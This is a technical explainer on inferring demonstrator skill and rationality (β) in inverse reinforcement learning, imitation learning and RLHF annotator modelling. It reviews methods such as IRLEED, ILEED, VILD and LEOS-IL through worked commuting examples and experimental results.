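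The excess of $k+N$ leaves the shared reward undetermined. For any θ, setting every β$_i$ to 1 and each ε$_i$ to $u_i-\theta$ gives the same predictions. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true θ maximises the likelihood, but acknowledge that it is not the only θ that does, and say they therefore can't guarantee recovering it. In fact, every θ reaches the same maximum, including one that reverses all the true preferences, so the likelihood alone can't distinguish the true reward from any other.

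If nobody had a bias, each $u_i$ would be a multiple of the same θ, and only the scale would remain open.

### How IRLEED chooses among the explanations

IRLEED improves its estimates in small steps, following the gradient, which gives the direction in which the likelihood rises fastest. Let $g_i$ be the difference between what demonstrator $i$ did and what the current model predicts, measured in average feature totals such as minutes saved. The gradients are

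$$\nabla_\theta=\sum_i \beta_i g_i,\qquad \nabla_{\epsilon_i}=\beta_i g_i,\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial\beta_i}=(\theta+\epsilon_i)^\top g_i$$

The first moves the shared reward towards what the demonstrators did, giving more weight to the precise ones. The second adjusts each demonstrator's bias in the same way. The third raises β$_i$ if the demonstrator earned more than the model predicted, measured by their own distorted reward, and lowers it if they earned less.

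Suppose the only feature is whether a driver saves ten minutes. The model starts with θ = 1, no biases and a β of 1 for everyone, so it predicts route A on 73% of mornings. This is right for Ann, but Ben takes A on 95%, so his $g$ is 0.22. The gradients for the shared value of time, Ben's personal bias and Ben's precision are then all 0.22. Ben's choices could mean that time is worth more to everybody, that Ben overvalues it, or that he chooses more precisely. Once any mixture of these changes makes the predicted rate correct for every driver, all the gradients become zero and the estimates stop changing.

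The outcome depends on where the estimates start and which are updated first. In their gridworld experiments, Beliaev and Pedarsani updated θ until it converged, then the biases and βs, and repeated this cycle once. The step size was 0.2 for θ, 0.1 for the biases and 0.05 for the βs. These choices favour explaining behaviour by the shared reward where possible, which is sensible, but the preference comes from the procedure rather than the demonstrations.

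Beliaev and Pedarsani point out that nothing in the likelihood stops the model from learning a shared reward of zero and a separate reward for each demonstrator, so their neural-network version penalises the squared size of the biases. Suppose Ann slightly favours a route with a bridge and Ben slightly avoids it, by 0.2 each. A shared reward that ignores the bridge gives a penalty of 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. One that matches Ann's taste leaves Ben with a bias of −0.4 and gives a penalty of 0.16, so the penalty favours the shared reward that ignores the bridge.

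If both drivers favoured the bridge by 0.2, the penalty would be lowest when the shared reward included that preference. IRLEED can therefore average out mistakes in different directions, but it treats a mistake that everyone makes as part of the goal. It also can't distinguish a bias from a difference in taste, since an ε$_i$ that favours passing a bakery might describe a driver who misjudges the route or one who wants to buy bread.

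The penalty does not fix the scale either. Dividing θ and all the biases by 10 and multiplying every β by 10 leaves the predictions unchanged but cuts the penalty to a hundredth of its value. The penalty therefore favours ever smaller rewards and ever larger βs. In practice, β starts from a preset value and training runs for a limited number of steps, so the estimates may not drift far. But the final β then partly depends on these settings.

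### Better policies, but no check on skill

IRLEED can still be useful for learning a policy. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that if each demonstrator supplies the same number of trajectories, ordinary maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning on the pooled demonstrations produces a policy whose reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards. Cloning the pooled demonstrations has the same limitation.

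The gridworld experiments with IRLEED covered 121 combinations of precision and accuracy. For each combination, five simulated demonstrators provided 40 trajectories each, and the experiment was repeated 100 times. IRLEED's policy earned 30.3% more reward on average than the ordinary method's. The advantage was largest when demonstrators were biased but precise, which suggests that much of the benefit came from modelling the biases rather than the βs. The conditions suited IRLEED because the demonstrators followed the model it assumes, and their biases were random with an average of zero, so they tended to cancel out.

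The method was tested with neural networks on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft, with three demonstrators for each. The table shows the learned policies' returns as multiples of the best demonstrator's return, when the methods learned from recordings alone. IQ is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that treats all demonstrators alike.

| Demonstrators | Task | IQ | ILEED | IRLEED |
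|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | Balancing | 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Noisy and biased | Landing | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.34 |
| Biased only | Balancing | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Biased only | Landing | 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.14 |

IRLEED matched or beat the alternatives in every row of the table, and its policies were better than the best demonstrator's. This is possible because a reward inferred from three flawed demonstrators may contain less error than the behavior of any one of them. When the demonstrators were neither noisy nor biased, IRLEED had no advantage.

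The Atari experiments combined recordings from a trained program with recordings of skilled human players. On Space Invaders, training on both raised IRLEED's score from 768 to 910, while IQ's stayed at about 755. On Qbert, IRLEED's score rose from 8,049 to 9,336, and IQ's from 8,092 to 8,182.

But the human players were better than the program. They averaged 1,801 points to its 1,285 on Space Invaders, and 17,340 to its 14,760 on Qbert. Their recordings were harder to learn from because they came from screenshots of a web browser, with different colours and a different sampling rate. IRLEED scored only 123 on Space Invaders when trained on the human recordings alone. If the method gave the human players a low β, it was right to rely less on their recordings, but reading that β as a measure of skill would wrongly rank the players below the program.

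In the last experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned to hop using demonstrations from one good demonstrator and two worse ones. IRLEED did better than IQ on the mixture but worse than when it trained on the good demonstrator alone, so anyone who already knew which demonstrator was good would have done better to discard the other two.

None of these experiments tests whether IRLEED measures skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani chose the βs of many of their simulated demonstrators, but they don't report, even in the appendix, how these compare with the βs that the method recovered. They examined the recovered reward only in the gridworld, and say they cannot guarantee that it is better than the ordinary method's.

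### The cost of a wrong β

Many researchers avoid inferring β by setting it to 1 or some other default. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, measured how much harm this does. They used a 10-by-10 grid of coloured squares, with a reward for each of four colours. The observer considered 1,000 possible rewards, saw only five pieces of feedback, and then planned with the posterior mean reward.

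Overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose ten minutes are worth £1 to Ann but her β is only 0.2 per pound, so she takes the better route 55% of the time. Over five mornings, there is a 41% chance that she takes the worse route more often. If she does, an observer who assumes a β of 10 and is deciding between her real preference and its exact opposite would favour the wrong one by at least 22,000 to 1. With the right β, the odds for the wrong preference would be between 1.2 and 2.7 to 1, and a few more mornings could easily reverse them.

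Ghosal and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a person's choice is worse than the best option by $d$, its probability under the true reward is at most $e^{-\beta d}$, where β is the assumed value. Each mistake therefore counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises. A very low β leaves the posterior close to the prior.

This doesn't contradict Skalse and Abate's result that a wrong β leaves the ranking of policies intact, because their result applies to unlimited data and lets the inferred reward grow or shrink to compensate. Ghosal and colleagues' observer had only five pieces of feedback and couldn't compensate in this way, since every candidate reward had the same size.

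They also claim that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward has the highest likelihood whatever β the observer assumes. This is wrong in general, and their proof omits the denominator of the Boltzmann formula. Suppose ten minutes are worth £1 to Ann, the observer thinks they may be worth £1 or £2, and she takes route A every morning. With an assumed β of 1, each choice has probability 73% under the true value and 88% under the false one, so the observer will settle on £2. The advice to err on the low side still holds in this example, since route A is better under both values.

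In the simulations as well, assuming too low a β barely affected the machine's performance but made the inferred weights less accurate. One likely reason is that a machine that assumes a low β averages over many different rewards, which partly cancel out. The average can still point in roughly the right direction when its size is wrong. That is enough to choose a path across the grid, but not to decide whether advice is worth 20p of annoyance to Ann.

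### Fitting β with a known reward

To estimate β, Ghosal and colleagues told the person what reward to pursue, collected feedback, and chose the β that made this feedback most probable. They used four known rewards with five pieces of feedback on each. For simulated people who followed the Boltzmann model, the average error in β was about 0.05, and the machine performed almost as well with the estimated β as with the true one.

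They also simulated people with systematic biases. Some undervalued the future, some paid too much attention to the most intense moments, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about what their actions would lead to. None of these people has a true β, but a fitted one can still describe how far to trust them. Fitting β helped with the first two biases. For people who had both, regret was 0.11 with a fitted β and 0.37 with a β of 1, on a scale where 0 is as good as knowing the true reward and 1 is no better than acting at random. An observer who knew the biases exactly had a regret of 0.05.

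Fitting β on the known rewards didn't help with optimistic people, because their best β varied considerably from one reward to another and the fitted value could be wrong for the unknown reward. For people who cared very little about the future, the fitted β hardly varied and the Boltzmann model predicted their behaviour well, but the observer still couldn't tell which reward was right because nearly all the candidates predicted that behaviour equally well.

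Chan and colleagues found that a Boltzmann observer, which in their study assumed a β of 10, can do worse than one that ignores the demonstrations. Ghosal and colleagues found that raising the assumed β from 1 to 5 worsened inference from shortsighted people, and lowering it to 0.5 improved it. Some of the harm that Chan and colleagues attribute to the wrong model may therefore come from assuming too high a β.

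The drawback of fitting β is that someone has to persuade people to pursue a reward they have been given. Ghosal and colleagues call this "incepting" a reward into a person's head, and admit that it may be difficult outside the laboratory. They suggest instead estimating β from ordinary behaviour by averaging over the possible rewards, which would again require a prior and a fixed scale.

### When comparisons tell more than demonstrations

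A person may be better at recognising a good path than at producing one. Ghosal and colleagues therefore fit a separate β for each kind of feedback: demonstrations, choices between two recorded paths, and decisions about when to stop a robot. They model a choice between two paths by applying the Boltzmann formula to the total reward along each.

Even when a person has the same β for all three kinds of feedback, which kind is most informative depends on the value of β. Demonstrations, which reveal a choice among all possible paths, are the most informative at high β, but comparisons are more informative at low β.

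Suppose an observer wants to know whether Ann loves or hates motorways. One of her routes is all motorway, one has none, and 18 others are half and half. If she loves motorways, these are worth 1, −1 and 0 to her, and if she hates them, the first two values swap. With a β of 0.5, she takes one of the two extreme routes only 11% of the time. Otherwise she takes a mixed route, which is no evidence either way. If the observer instead asks her to choose between the two extreme routes, every answer is evidence, and it is exactly as strong as seeing her take an extreme route in a demonstration. With a β of 10 this advantage almost disappears, because she would take an extreme route more than 99.9% of the time anyway.

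Comparisons also have a weakness, because the observer has to know what to ask. If Ann hates hills but doesn't care about motorways, asking her about motorways won't reveal her dislike of hills, whereas if she were a precise demonstrator, she would avoid hills without being asked.

A robot that chooses its own questions therefore needs β both to decide what to ask and to interpret the answer. In one simulation, the true βs were 0.1 for demonstrations, 1 for stopping and 10 for comparisons. A robot that assumed 1 for all three did worse mainly because it asked for the wrong kind of feedback. In another simulation, demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and the robot overestimated every β. It usually asked for the right kind but trusted the answers too much.

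Ghosal and colleagues tested this on seven people, who each gave 25 demonstrations and 25 comparisons. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps a second, and the marker kept sliding if they pressed nothing. They had unlimited time for comparisons. Fitting β improved the inferred reward for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but not significantly for comparisons (p = 0.34), which participants answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot chose which feedback to request (p = 0.0001). The error bars treat the 35 trials as independent, although only seven people took part. If the significance tests do too, the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

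The study also shows why β is an awkward measure of a person's skill. The same people, pursuing the same rewards, were much more reliable with one interface than with the other. They understood the rewards well enough to compare paths, so a low β for their demonstrations would mostly reflect their trouble with the arrow keys.

### Comparisons from several people

When the data are choices between options, a person's utility (the value they place on each option) can take the place of a reward. Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, estimates one person's utility function and the scale of their errors together, using what the analyst already knows about the person's attitude to risk. As with β, the scale of the errors has a definite meaning only once the range of the utilities is fixed.

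When there are several people, the observer can use agreement between them. In *Relatively Rational*, Yamagata and colleagues (2024) assume that people share the same utilities and differ only in β, which corresponds to IRLEED without the personal biases. Their algorithm estimates the utilities and the ratios between the βs from the choices alone, with no test questions. It does not determine the absolute level of β.

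Their method estimates these ratios so that the observer needn't treat everyone as equally reliable. Suppose Ann has a β of 1 and Ben a β of 3, and both judge every pair of options. On average, they choose the better option 84% of the time when the options differ in utility by 1, and 98% of the time when the options differ by 3. An observer who assumes that Ann and Ben are equally reliable will conclude that the second difference is 2.2 times as large as the first, when it is three times as large.

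The distortion can be worse when people judge different pairs. Suppose options A, B and C have utilities of 1.5, 1 and 0. Ben compares A with B, and Ann compares B with C. Ben's choices have log-odds of 1.5 and Ann's have log-odds of 1, so the observer infers utilities of 2.5, 1 and 0. The order is right, but a machine using these figures would choose a coin toss between A and C over getting B for certain, even though B has the higher true expected utility. The observer also can't infer the ratio between the two βs, because Ann and Ben have no comparison in common.

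Yamagata and colleagues report that when simple agents used the learned utilities as rewards, their method gave better results than assuming equal rationality. They present it as a way to improve the training of language models, where companies ask many people which of two responses is better and fit a reward to their answers. The standard approach uses the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Boltzmann formula for two options. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this model as giving each response a score, with no parameter for the person judging. This in effect gives everybody a β of 1.

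Shared utilities are a stronger assumption for annotators of language model responses than for drivers who all want to arrive early. An annotator who prefers short answers when most others prefer long ones will get a low β, however carefully she chooses. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) assumes instead that annotators have different utilities but equally noisy choices. Under this assumption, a careless annotator looks like a careful one with weak preferences.

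Allowing annotators to vary in both tastes and reliability requires richer data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices can't identify the distribution of preferences among annotators, but rankings of three or more responses can. Suppose half of all annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C and the other half in the order C, B, A. Each response then wins half of its comparisons against each of the others, exactly as if everyone had answered at random. Full rankings would distinguish the two cases, because only two of the six possible orders would ever occur. Several answers from each annotator would also distinguish them, if the data recorded who gave each answer.

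Questions with known answers offer another way to measure reliability. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) considers two models of an annotator's commitment. In the first, each annotator has a β between 0 (random answers) and 1 (the ideal annotator). In the second, an annotator either answers at random or is fully committed, and the probability of being committed acts as an expertise weight.

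Difficult questions hardly distinguish the two models. Suppose an ideal annotator would answer a hard question correctly 62% of the time. An annotator with a β of 0.5 would be right 56% of the time, and so would one who answers at random half the time. On an easy question that the ideal annotator gets right 95% of the time, the annotator with a β of 0.5 would be right 81% of the time and the one who sometimes answers at random only 73%. Including some easy questions would therefore help a company tell whether its annotators are imprecise or inattentive.

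## Inferring skill without a reward

A company that has no questions with known answers can estimate how reliable its annotators are by comparing their answers with one another. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records, where several observers answer the same question about each patient and nobody knows the right answer. Their method uses only the answers and who gave them, and it infers no reward or utility.

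The method starts from a guess at the right answer for each patient and counts how often each observer departs from it. It then uses these error rates to work out how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the reliable observers, and repeats both steps with the result as its next guess. Dawid and Skene call this a "slow but sure" way to find the error rates that make the recorded answers most probable.

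A case with three observers shows why agreement reveals accuracy. Suppose each question has two equally common answers, and observer $i$ is right with probability $a_i$, independently of the others and whichever answer is true. Let $b_i=2a_i-1$, which is 1 for a perfect observer and 0 for one who guesses. Observers $i$ and $j$ then agree with probability

$$\frac{1+b_i b_j}{2}$$

If the first observer agrees with the second on 74% of patients and with the third on 66%, and the second and third agree on 62%, then $b_1b_2=0.48$, $b_1b_3=0.32$ and $b_2b_3=0.24$. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives $b_1^2=0.64$, so $b_1$ is either 0.8 or −0.8. If it is 0.8, the first observer is right 90% of the time, and the other two 80% and 70%. If it is −0.8, the observers are right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, with the same rates of agreement. An analyst can usually rule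 out the second solution by assuming that most observers do better than chance.

### When nobody answers the same question

Demonstrators are harder to compare than observers. Beliaev and colleagues point out that two demonstrators may never visit the same state, because each one's earlier actions affect which states come next. A chess novice who loses her queen early spends the rest of the game in positions that a grandmaster rarely reaches. The best policy may also take different actions in the same state, so a departure from the most common action need not be a mistake. In the chess archive that Zhang and colleagues used, most positions between move 16 and the endgame occur only once, so the move played there can't be compared with another player's.

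A method for demonstrations therefore has to carry information from one state to another. A neural network can do this for the policy by treating similar positions alike, and an estimate of skill carries over information about which demonstrators to trust. Suppose ten drivers each pass a junction once, and Ben takes the better road while the other nine choose at random. A majority vote, with ties broken at random, picks the better road 62% of the time. A machine that had learned at other junctions that only Ben is reliable would follow him and be right every time.

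### Mixing a good policy with random actions

Beliaev and colleagues built such a method, ILEED, the forerunner of IRLEED. It assumes that there is one good policy $\pi^*$, which each demonstrator follows part of the time, acting at random otherwise. With $k$ possible actions, demonstrator $i$ has the policy

$$\pi_i(a\mid s)=\rho_i\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\rho_i}{k}$$

The expertise weight $\rho_i$ is 1 for somebody who always follows the good policy and 0 for somebody who acts at random. Unlike β, it does not account for how bad a mistake is. When a chess player with a weight of 0.9 acts at random, she is as likely to give away her queen as to make any other legal move.

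ILEED fits the good policy and the weights together to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. If every weight is 1, this is ordinary behavioural cloning.

The commute has two routes, so if the good policy takes A with probability $p$, a driver with weight ρ takes it with probability $\tfrac12+\rho(p-\tfrac12)$. Ann takes A 73% of the time, 23 points above chance, and Ben takes it 95% of the time, 45 points above chance. Their weights are 0.46 and 0.90 if the good policy always takes A, and about 0.51 and 1 if it takes A 95% of the time. Both values of $p$, and any in between, fit the log equally well with the matching weights, so the log determines only the ratio of the weights, which is about 2.

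Ben's β, by contrast, is about three times Ann's. The two measures differ most when a driver is nearly perfect. A driver who improves from 90% to 99% more than doubles her β, but her weight rises only from 0.80 to 0.98 if the good policy always picks A. "Twice as skilled" therefore means little without specifying the model of mistakes.

This ambiguity is milder than the scale ambiguity in β, because a weight can't exceed 1 and a probability can't exceed 100%. Ben is so consistent that these limits confine both his weight and the good policy's probability of taking A to a narrow range. For two drivers who take A on 55% and 60% of mornings, the good policy could take A anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time, so the better driver's weight could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.

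The assumption that bad actions are random also determines which route counts as good. A mixture of the good policy and coin tosses never takes the good route less than half the time, so ILEED treats any consistent preference as a sign of skill. This fails with the two colleagues who each take A on only 10 mornings in 100. If A is the good route, their best-fitting weight is 0, which predicts A on half their mornings. If B is the good route, ILEED fits the colleagues perfectly and gives Ann and Ben weights of 0. Over 100 mornings each, the log is about 500,000 times as probable under the second explanation. ILEED would therefore learn to take B, the slow route, and would rate Ben as no better than random.

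### What could fix the level

Beliaev and colleagues also let the weight vary from state to state, and prove that under certain conditions this removes the ambiguity. They give each state a list of numbers, called an embedding, for how much each of several skills matters there. Each demonstrator has a matching list for how good they are at each skill. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the log-odds of the demonstrator's weight in that state.

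The three-state example in which cloning averaged two demonstrators shows how this helps. In the first state, they take the first action 80% and 40% of the time and split the rest evenly between the other two. Many combinations of policy and weights could explain their behavior in this state alone. The good policy may take the three actions with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, with weights of 1 and 0.14 for the demonstrators, or it may always take the first action, with weights of 0.7 and 0.1. In the third state, the demonstrators swap roles.

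In the middle state, both demonstrators choose the second and third actions equally often and never take the first. Somebody who sometimes acted at random would occasionally take the first action, so both must have a weight of 1 there. Suppose the observer knows that the first state requires one skill, the third requires another, and the middle state requires both equally. The log-odds in the middle state are then the sum of the log-odds in the two outer states. Under the second explanation, each demonstrator's log-odds are 0.85 in one outer state and −2.20 in the other. These sum to −1.35, which corresponds to a weight of 0.21. A demonstrator with this weight would take the first action at least 26% of the time, so the second explanation fails. Under the first explanation, each demonstrator has a weight of 1 in one outer state. The log-odds there are infinite, so the sum is infinite too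 and the weight in the middle state is 1, as required.

The general result is that the good policy alone has the highest likelihood if three conditions hold: the observer knows the embeddings, each state's embedding is a weighted sum of other states' embeddings, and no rescaling of the weights satisfies all these sums for every demonstrator at once. Each additional demonstrator makes such a rescaling less likely to exist.

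In practice ILEED has to learn the embeddings too, and this can bring the ambiguity back. In the example, the likelihood allows the middle state to have the embedding (−20, −20) instead of (1, 1). The log-odds there become −20 × −1.35 = 27, the weight is practically 1, and the second explanation fits again. The demonstrations don't rule this out, though it would be strange if being good at either skill made a demonstrator worse in the middle state. The result also doesn't help if each demonstrator has the same weight in every state, as in three of ILEED's four experiments. The observer can then divide everybody's weight by the same factor in every state, just as with Ann and Ben.

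### Where ILEED's gains come from

The first experiment used MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. Ten simulated demonstrators mixed a trained policy with random actions, exactly as ILEED assumes. The table gives the average return of the learned policies on the two harder tasks, avoiding obstacles and unlocking a door. The highest possible return is 1.

| Demonstrators' weights | Obstacles, cloning | Obstacles, ILEED | Door, cloning | Door, ILEED |
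|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.99, nine at 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
| Five at 0.99, five at 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Evenly spread from 0.05 to 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| All ten at 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

In the first row, ILEED learned well from one good demonstrator even though the other nine were almost random, as one would hope. The last row is puzzling because ILEED beat cloning by a wide margin even though all ten demonstrators were equally good, which left no differences in skill to find. The 1% of random actions can't have done much harm by themselves, because a demonstrator with a weight of only 0.9 earned 0.94 among the obstacles, so cloning must have failed to reproduce its demonstrators. One possible reason is that a single stray action greatly lowers a cloned policy's likelihood if the policy gives that action almost no probability,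 whereas ILEED can treat the action as noise. This may also explain some of the benefit in the other rows.

ILEED did not always beat its best demonstrator either. In a separate series of 100 trials, Beliaev and colleagues trained it 20 times per trial and kept the version with the highest likelihood. That version beat the best demonstrator in every trial on an empty grid, in 29% of those with obstacles and in none of those with the door.

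ILEED's most convincing experiment placed three tasks in a row and used three demonstrators, each a specialist in one task. On the other two tasks, each demonstrator followed the trained policy only some of the time. The table compares ILEED with versions that ignore either the state or the demonstrator's identity when estimating expertise.

| Weight outside own speciality | Best demonstrator | Cloning | ILEED, ignoring the state | ILEED, ignoring identity | ILEED |
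|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

When the specialists acted almost randomly outside their own tasks, ILEED needed both the demonstrator's identity and the state. Its advantage disappeared when all the demonstrators were good at every task.

The human data came from the six robot-arm operators in Mandlekar and colleagues' square-nut task. Because the actions are continuous, ILEED divides the variance of the good policy by the expertise weight instead of mixing in uniform noise. The figures are success rates in per cent for ILEED and for the variant of cloning that uses recent observations.

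| Operators | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Two worst | 39.3 | 46.7 |
| Two middling | 45.3 | 53.3 |
| Two best | 66.0 | 72.7 |
| Worst and middling | 55.3 | 59.3 |
| Worst and best | 73.3 | 77.3 |
| Middling and best | 74.0 | 77.3 |
| All six | 78.0 | 78.0 |

These results are only weak evidence that ILEED's estimates of human skill were what helped, although Beliaev and colleagues conclude that modelling expertise consistently improves learning from people. ILEED gained about seven points when the two operators were similarly skilled, about four when the groups differed in skill, and nothing with all six operators. If the benefit came from telling good operators from bad ones, the gain should have been larger when skill differed. Some of this pattern could be chance, because each figure comes from only three training runs.

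### Skill as steadiness

Tangkaratt, Han and colleagues (2019), in *VILD*, considered a reward-free model similar to ILEED's but decided against it, because a cloned policy makes small errors that lead it into states the demonstrations don't cover, where it makes larger ones. VILD infers a reward along with skill, then uses reinforcement learning, which can train the policy in those states too.

In VILD's model, every demonstrator intends a good action but executes it with Gaussian noise, and the variance of this noise measures the lack of skill. This suits actions that are quantities, such as a steering angle. Suppose Ann's steering angle at one bend has a variance of 5 and Ben's has a variance of 2. Part of each variance may come from the good policy, which can itself vary. Ben's noise variance could then be anything from 0 to 2, and Ann's is always 3 more than his. Adding noise therefore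 determines the difference between two demonstrators' noise variances, while ILEED's division of the variance determines the ratio between the demonstrators.

Tangkaratt and colleagues tested VILD on simulated robots with ten demonstrators, whose noise had standard deviations from 0.01 to 1. VILD ranked the demonstrators correctly, and its noise estimates were close to the true values except for the least skilled demonstrators, whose recordings varied so much that their noise was hard to estimate.

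Here the skill estimates usually helped the policy. When VILD drew its training examples mainly from the demonstrators it had rated highly, its return on a simulated cheetah rose from 1,848 to 4,559, close to the 4,624 achieved by the program used to generate the demonstrations. The exception was a simulated humanoid with the same kind of noise, where the return fell from 4,840 to 3,781.

### Bad actions from a second policy

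Real mistakes are rarely random in either of these senses. Pan and colleagues give the example of a demonstrator who struggles with one particular skill but otherwise acts sensibly. Their method, LEOS-IL, replaces the random actions with an unknown second policy that is worse than the first. All the demonstrators share the same two policies and differ only in how much of their data comes from each:

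$$d_i(s,a)=\rho_i\,d_{\text{good}}(s,a)+(1-\rho_i)\,d_{\text{bad}}(s,a)$$

Here $d_i(s,a)$ is how often demonstrator $i$'s recordings contain action $a$ in state $s$, and the other two terms are the corresponding frequencies for the good and bad policies.

The extra freedom makes the weights harder to identify. If the good policy takes route A with probability $p$ and the bad one with probability $q$, Ann's weight is $(0.73-q)/(p-q)$. This is 0.73 if the good policy always takes A and the bad one never does, but 0 if the bad policy takes A 73% of the time, as Ann does. The ratio of Ann's weight to Ben's is no longer fixed either. Pan and colleagues therefore assume that the data contain some state–action pairs that only the good policy would produce and some that only the bad one would. On the commute, this means that one policy always takes A and the other always takes B.

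Ann and Ben then have weights of 0.73 and 0.95. But the model doesn't specify which policy is the good one. If the labels swap, the good policy always takes B, and the weights become 0.27 and 0.05. Ann is then the better driver, and a machine trained on these labels would take the slow route every morning. This is the same mirror image as with the three observers, and it has the same effect as the planner that always picks the worst option.

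Pan and colleagues settle the matter by asking an expert about a few state–action pairs. They used five questions in their main experiments and found that one worked about as well. Assuming instead that most demonstrators are better than chance would not always work. If the two colleagues who prefer B join the log, the four weights are either 0.73, 0.95, 0.10 and 0.10 or 0.27, 0.05, 0.90 and 0.90. Majority opinion favours the wrong version, as it did with ILEED, but an expert can correct it by looking at one morning on route A.

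LEOS-IL finds the weights by learning to predict who supplied each state–action pair. If Ann and Ben contribute the same number of mornings, a good morning has a 57% chance of being Ben's and a bad one has an 84% chance of being Ann's, so knowing who supplied a pair helps in judging its quality. Pan and colleagues call the probability that a pair is good its optimality score. Given the weights, a formula converts this score into the probability that each demonstrator supplied the pair. LEOS-IL starts with random weights and trains a neural network to produce scores that correctly predict who supplied each pair. It then counts every pair with a score above 0.5 as good, takes each demonstrator's share of good pairs as the new weight, and repeats.

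The procedure can settle on nearly equal weights for all demonstrators, which don't show who is more skilled. Pan and colleagues restart it if the variance of the weights is below 0.0005. This assumes that the demonstrators' true weights vary by at least that much. If six demonstrators had true weights spread evenly from 0.07 to 0.13, the variance would be 0.00042, and LEOS-IL would restart even after finding the correct weights.

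### From a score to a policy

The score $f(s,a)$ then serves as a surrogate reward for reinforcement learning:

$$r(s,a)=-\log\left(1-f(s,a)\right)$$

A pair with a score of 0.5 receives a reward of about 0.7, and one with a score of 0.99 receives about 4.6. This reward measures how much an action resembles the good demonstrations. It doesn't estimate the task's own reward, such as how fast a simulated robot runs, which LEOS-IL never observes.

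Maximising resemblance can favour a worse policy. Suppose the good policy spends half its time on pairs with a reward of 4.6 and half on pairs with a reward of 0.7, for an average of about 2.6. A policy that repeated the first kind forever would average 4.6 without finishing the task. Pan and colleagues prove that their surrogate reward recovers the good policy, but only under a condition that rules out such shortcuts.

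While the new policy trains, LEOS-IL keeps adjusting the scores. It treats the policy's own behaviour as bad and repeatedly relabels the highest-scoring fraction of the demonstrations as good. On a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, with demonstrators' weights from 0.1 to 0.9, the final policy had a return of 6,085, compared with 1,342 for cloning and 1,428 for ILEED. This comparison is uneven because neither cloning nor ILEED trains its policy in the simulator. GAIL, a method that trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the demonstrations, had a return of 5,660 even though it received only the good pairs.

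### Estimated and true weights

Pan and colleagues knew the true weights because they had made the demonstrators, six for each simulated robot. When the true weights ranged from 0.1 to 0.9, the average error was below 0.004 on all five robots. The table shows the results for a narrower range of true weights, from 0.05 to 0.15.

| Robot | Lowest and highest estimates | Average error |
|---|---|---|
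| Swimmer | 0.077 and 0.177 | 0.028 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.086 and 0.190 | 0.037 |
| Ant | 0.148 and 0.246 | 0.097 |
| Hopper | 0.156 and 0.257 | 0.105 |
| Walker2d | 0.179 and 0.287 | 0.134 |

LEOS-IL still ranked the demonstrators correctly, and its estimated gap between the best and the worst was close to the true 0.10 on every robot. But all the estimates were too high. On Walker2d, the scores wrongly rated about 15% of the bad pairs as good, which raised every demonstrator's weight by a similar amount. The best demonstrator there was three times as likely as the worst to supply a good pair, but the estimates put the ratio at only 1.6.

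Even the accurate results come from favourable conditions. Pan and colleagues took the good pairs from the final version of a trained program and the bad ones from an early version, then mixed them in chosen proportions, so the data followed the assumed model exactly. A real driver who takes a wrong turning has to carry on from there, but the good actions in these data come from runs of the final program, which never had to recover from the early program's mistakes. The states alone may therefore help to show which program produced a pair.

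LEOS-IL also received information that a user wouldn't have. The fraction of demonstrations it relabelled as good was set to the true average share of good data, 0.5 in one test and 0.1 in the other. The choice of fraction matters a great deal when good data are scarce. On Ant, a fraction of 0.1 gave a return of 5,932, while 0.15 gave 3,663 and 0.2 gave 1,757. LEOS-IL's own estimates for the six demonstrators in that test average almost exactly 0.2, so a user who trusted them would have got a return little better than the 1,473 from plain cloning. Choosing too small a fraction did much less harm, so a cautious user should go well below the estimate.

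### Doing without skill estimates

A machine can sometimes outperform its demonstrators without estimating anyone's skill. One way is to always take the most popular action. A milder way is to make popular actions more likely. The clone of Ann and Ben takes route A on 84% of mornings. Squaring the probabilities of the two routes and rescaling them raises this to 96%, which is better than Ben. Zhang and colleagues call this milder method low-temperature sampling and prove that it works in two situations.

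In the first, a single demonstrator takes the best action except when acting at random. This is ILEED's model with one demonstrator. The argument extends easily to several, because averaging their policies gives

$$\bar\rho\,\pi^*(a\mid s)+\frac{1-\bar\rho}{k}$$

where $\bar\rho$ is the average weight of the demonstrators who supplied data in that state. The random part adds the same amount to every action, so the good policy's favourite action remains the most popular. If ILEED's assumptions hold and data are unlimited, a low-temperature clone therefore finds that action in every state without learning who is skilled. The weights are useful because data are limited, as at the junction that each driver passed only once.

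In the second situation, each demonstrator is perfect in one part of the task and acts at random in the rest. ILEED's test with three specialists was close to this. The clone in that test had a return of only 0.10, but a clone that copies the specialists' random actions along with their good ones is bound to do badly. Low-temperature cloning might have closed part of the gap with ILEED, but Beliaev and colleagues don't report a separate comparison with it.

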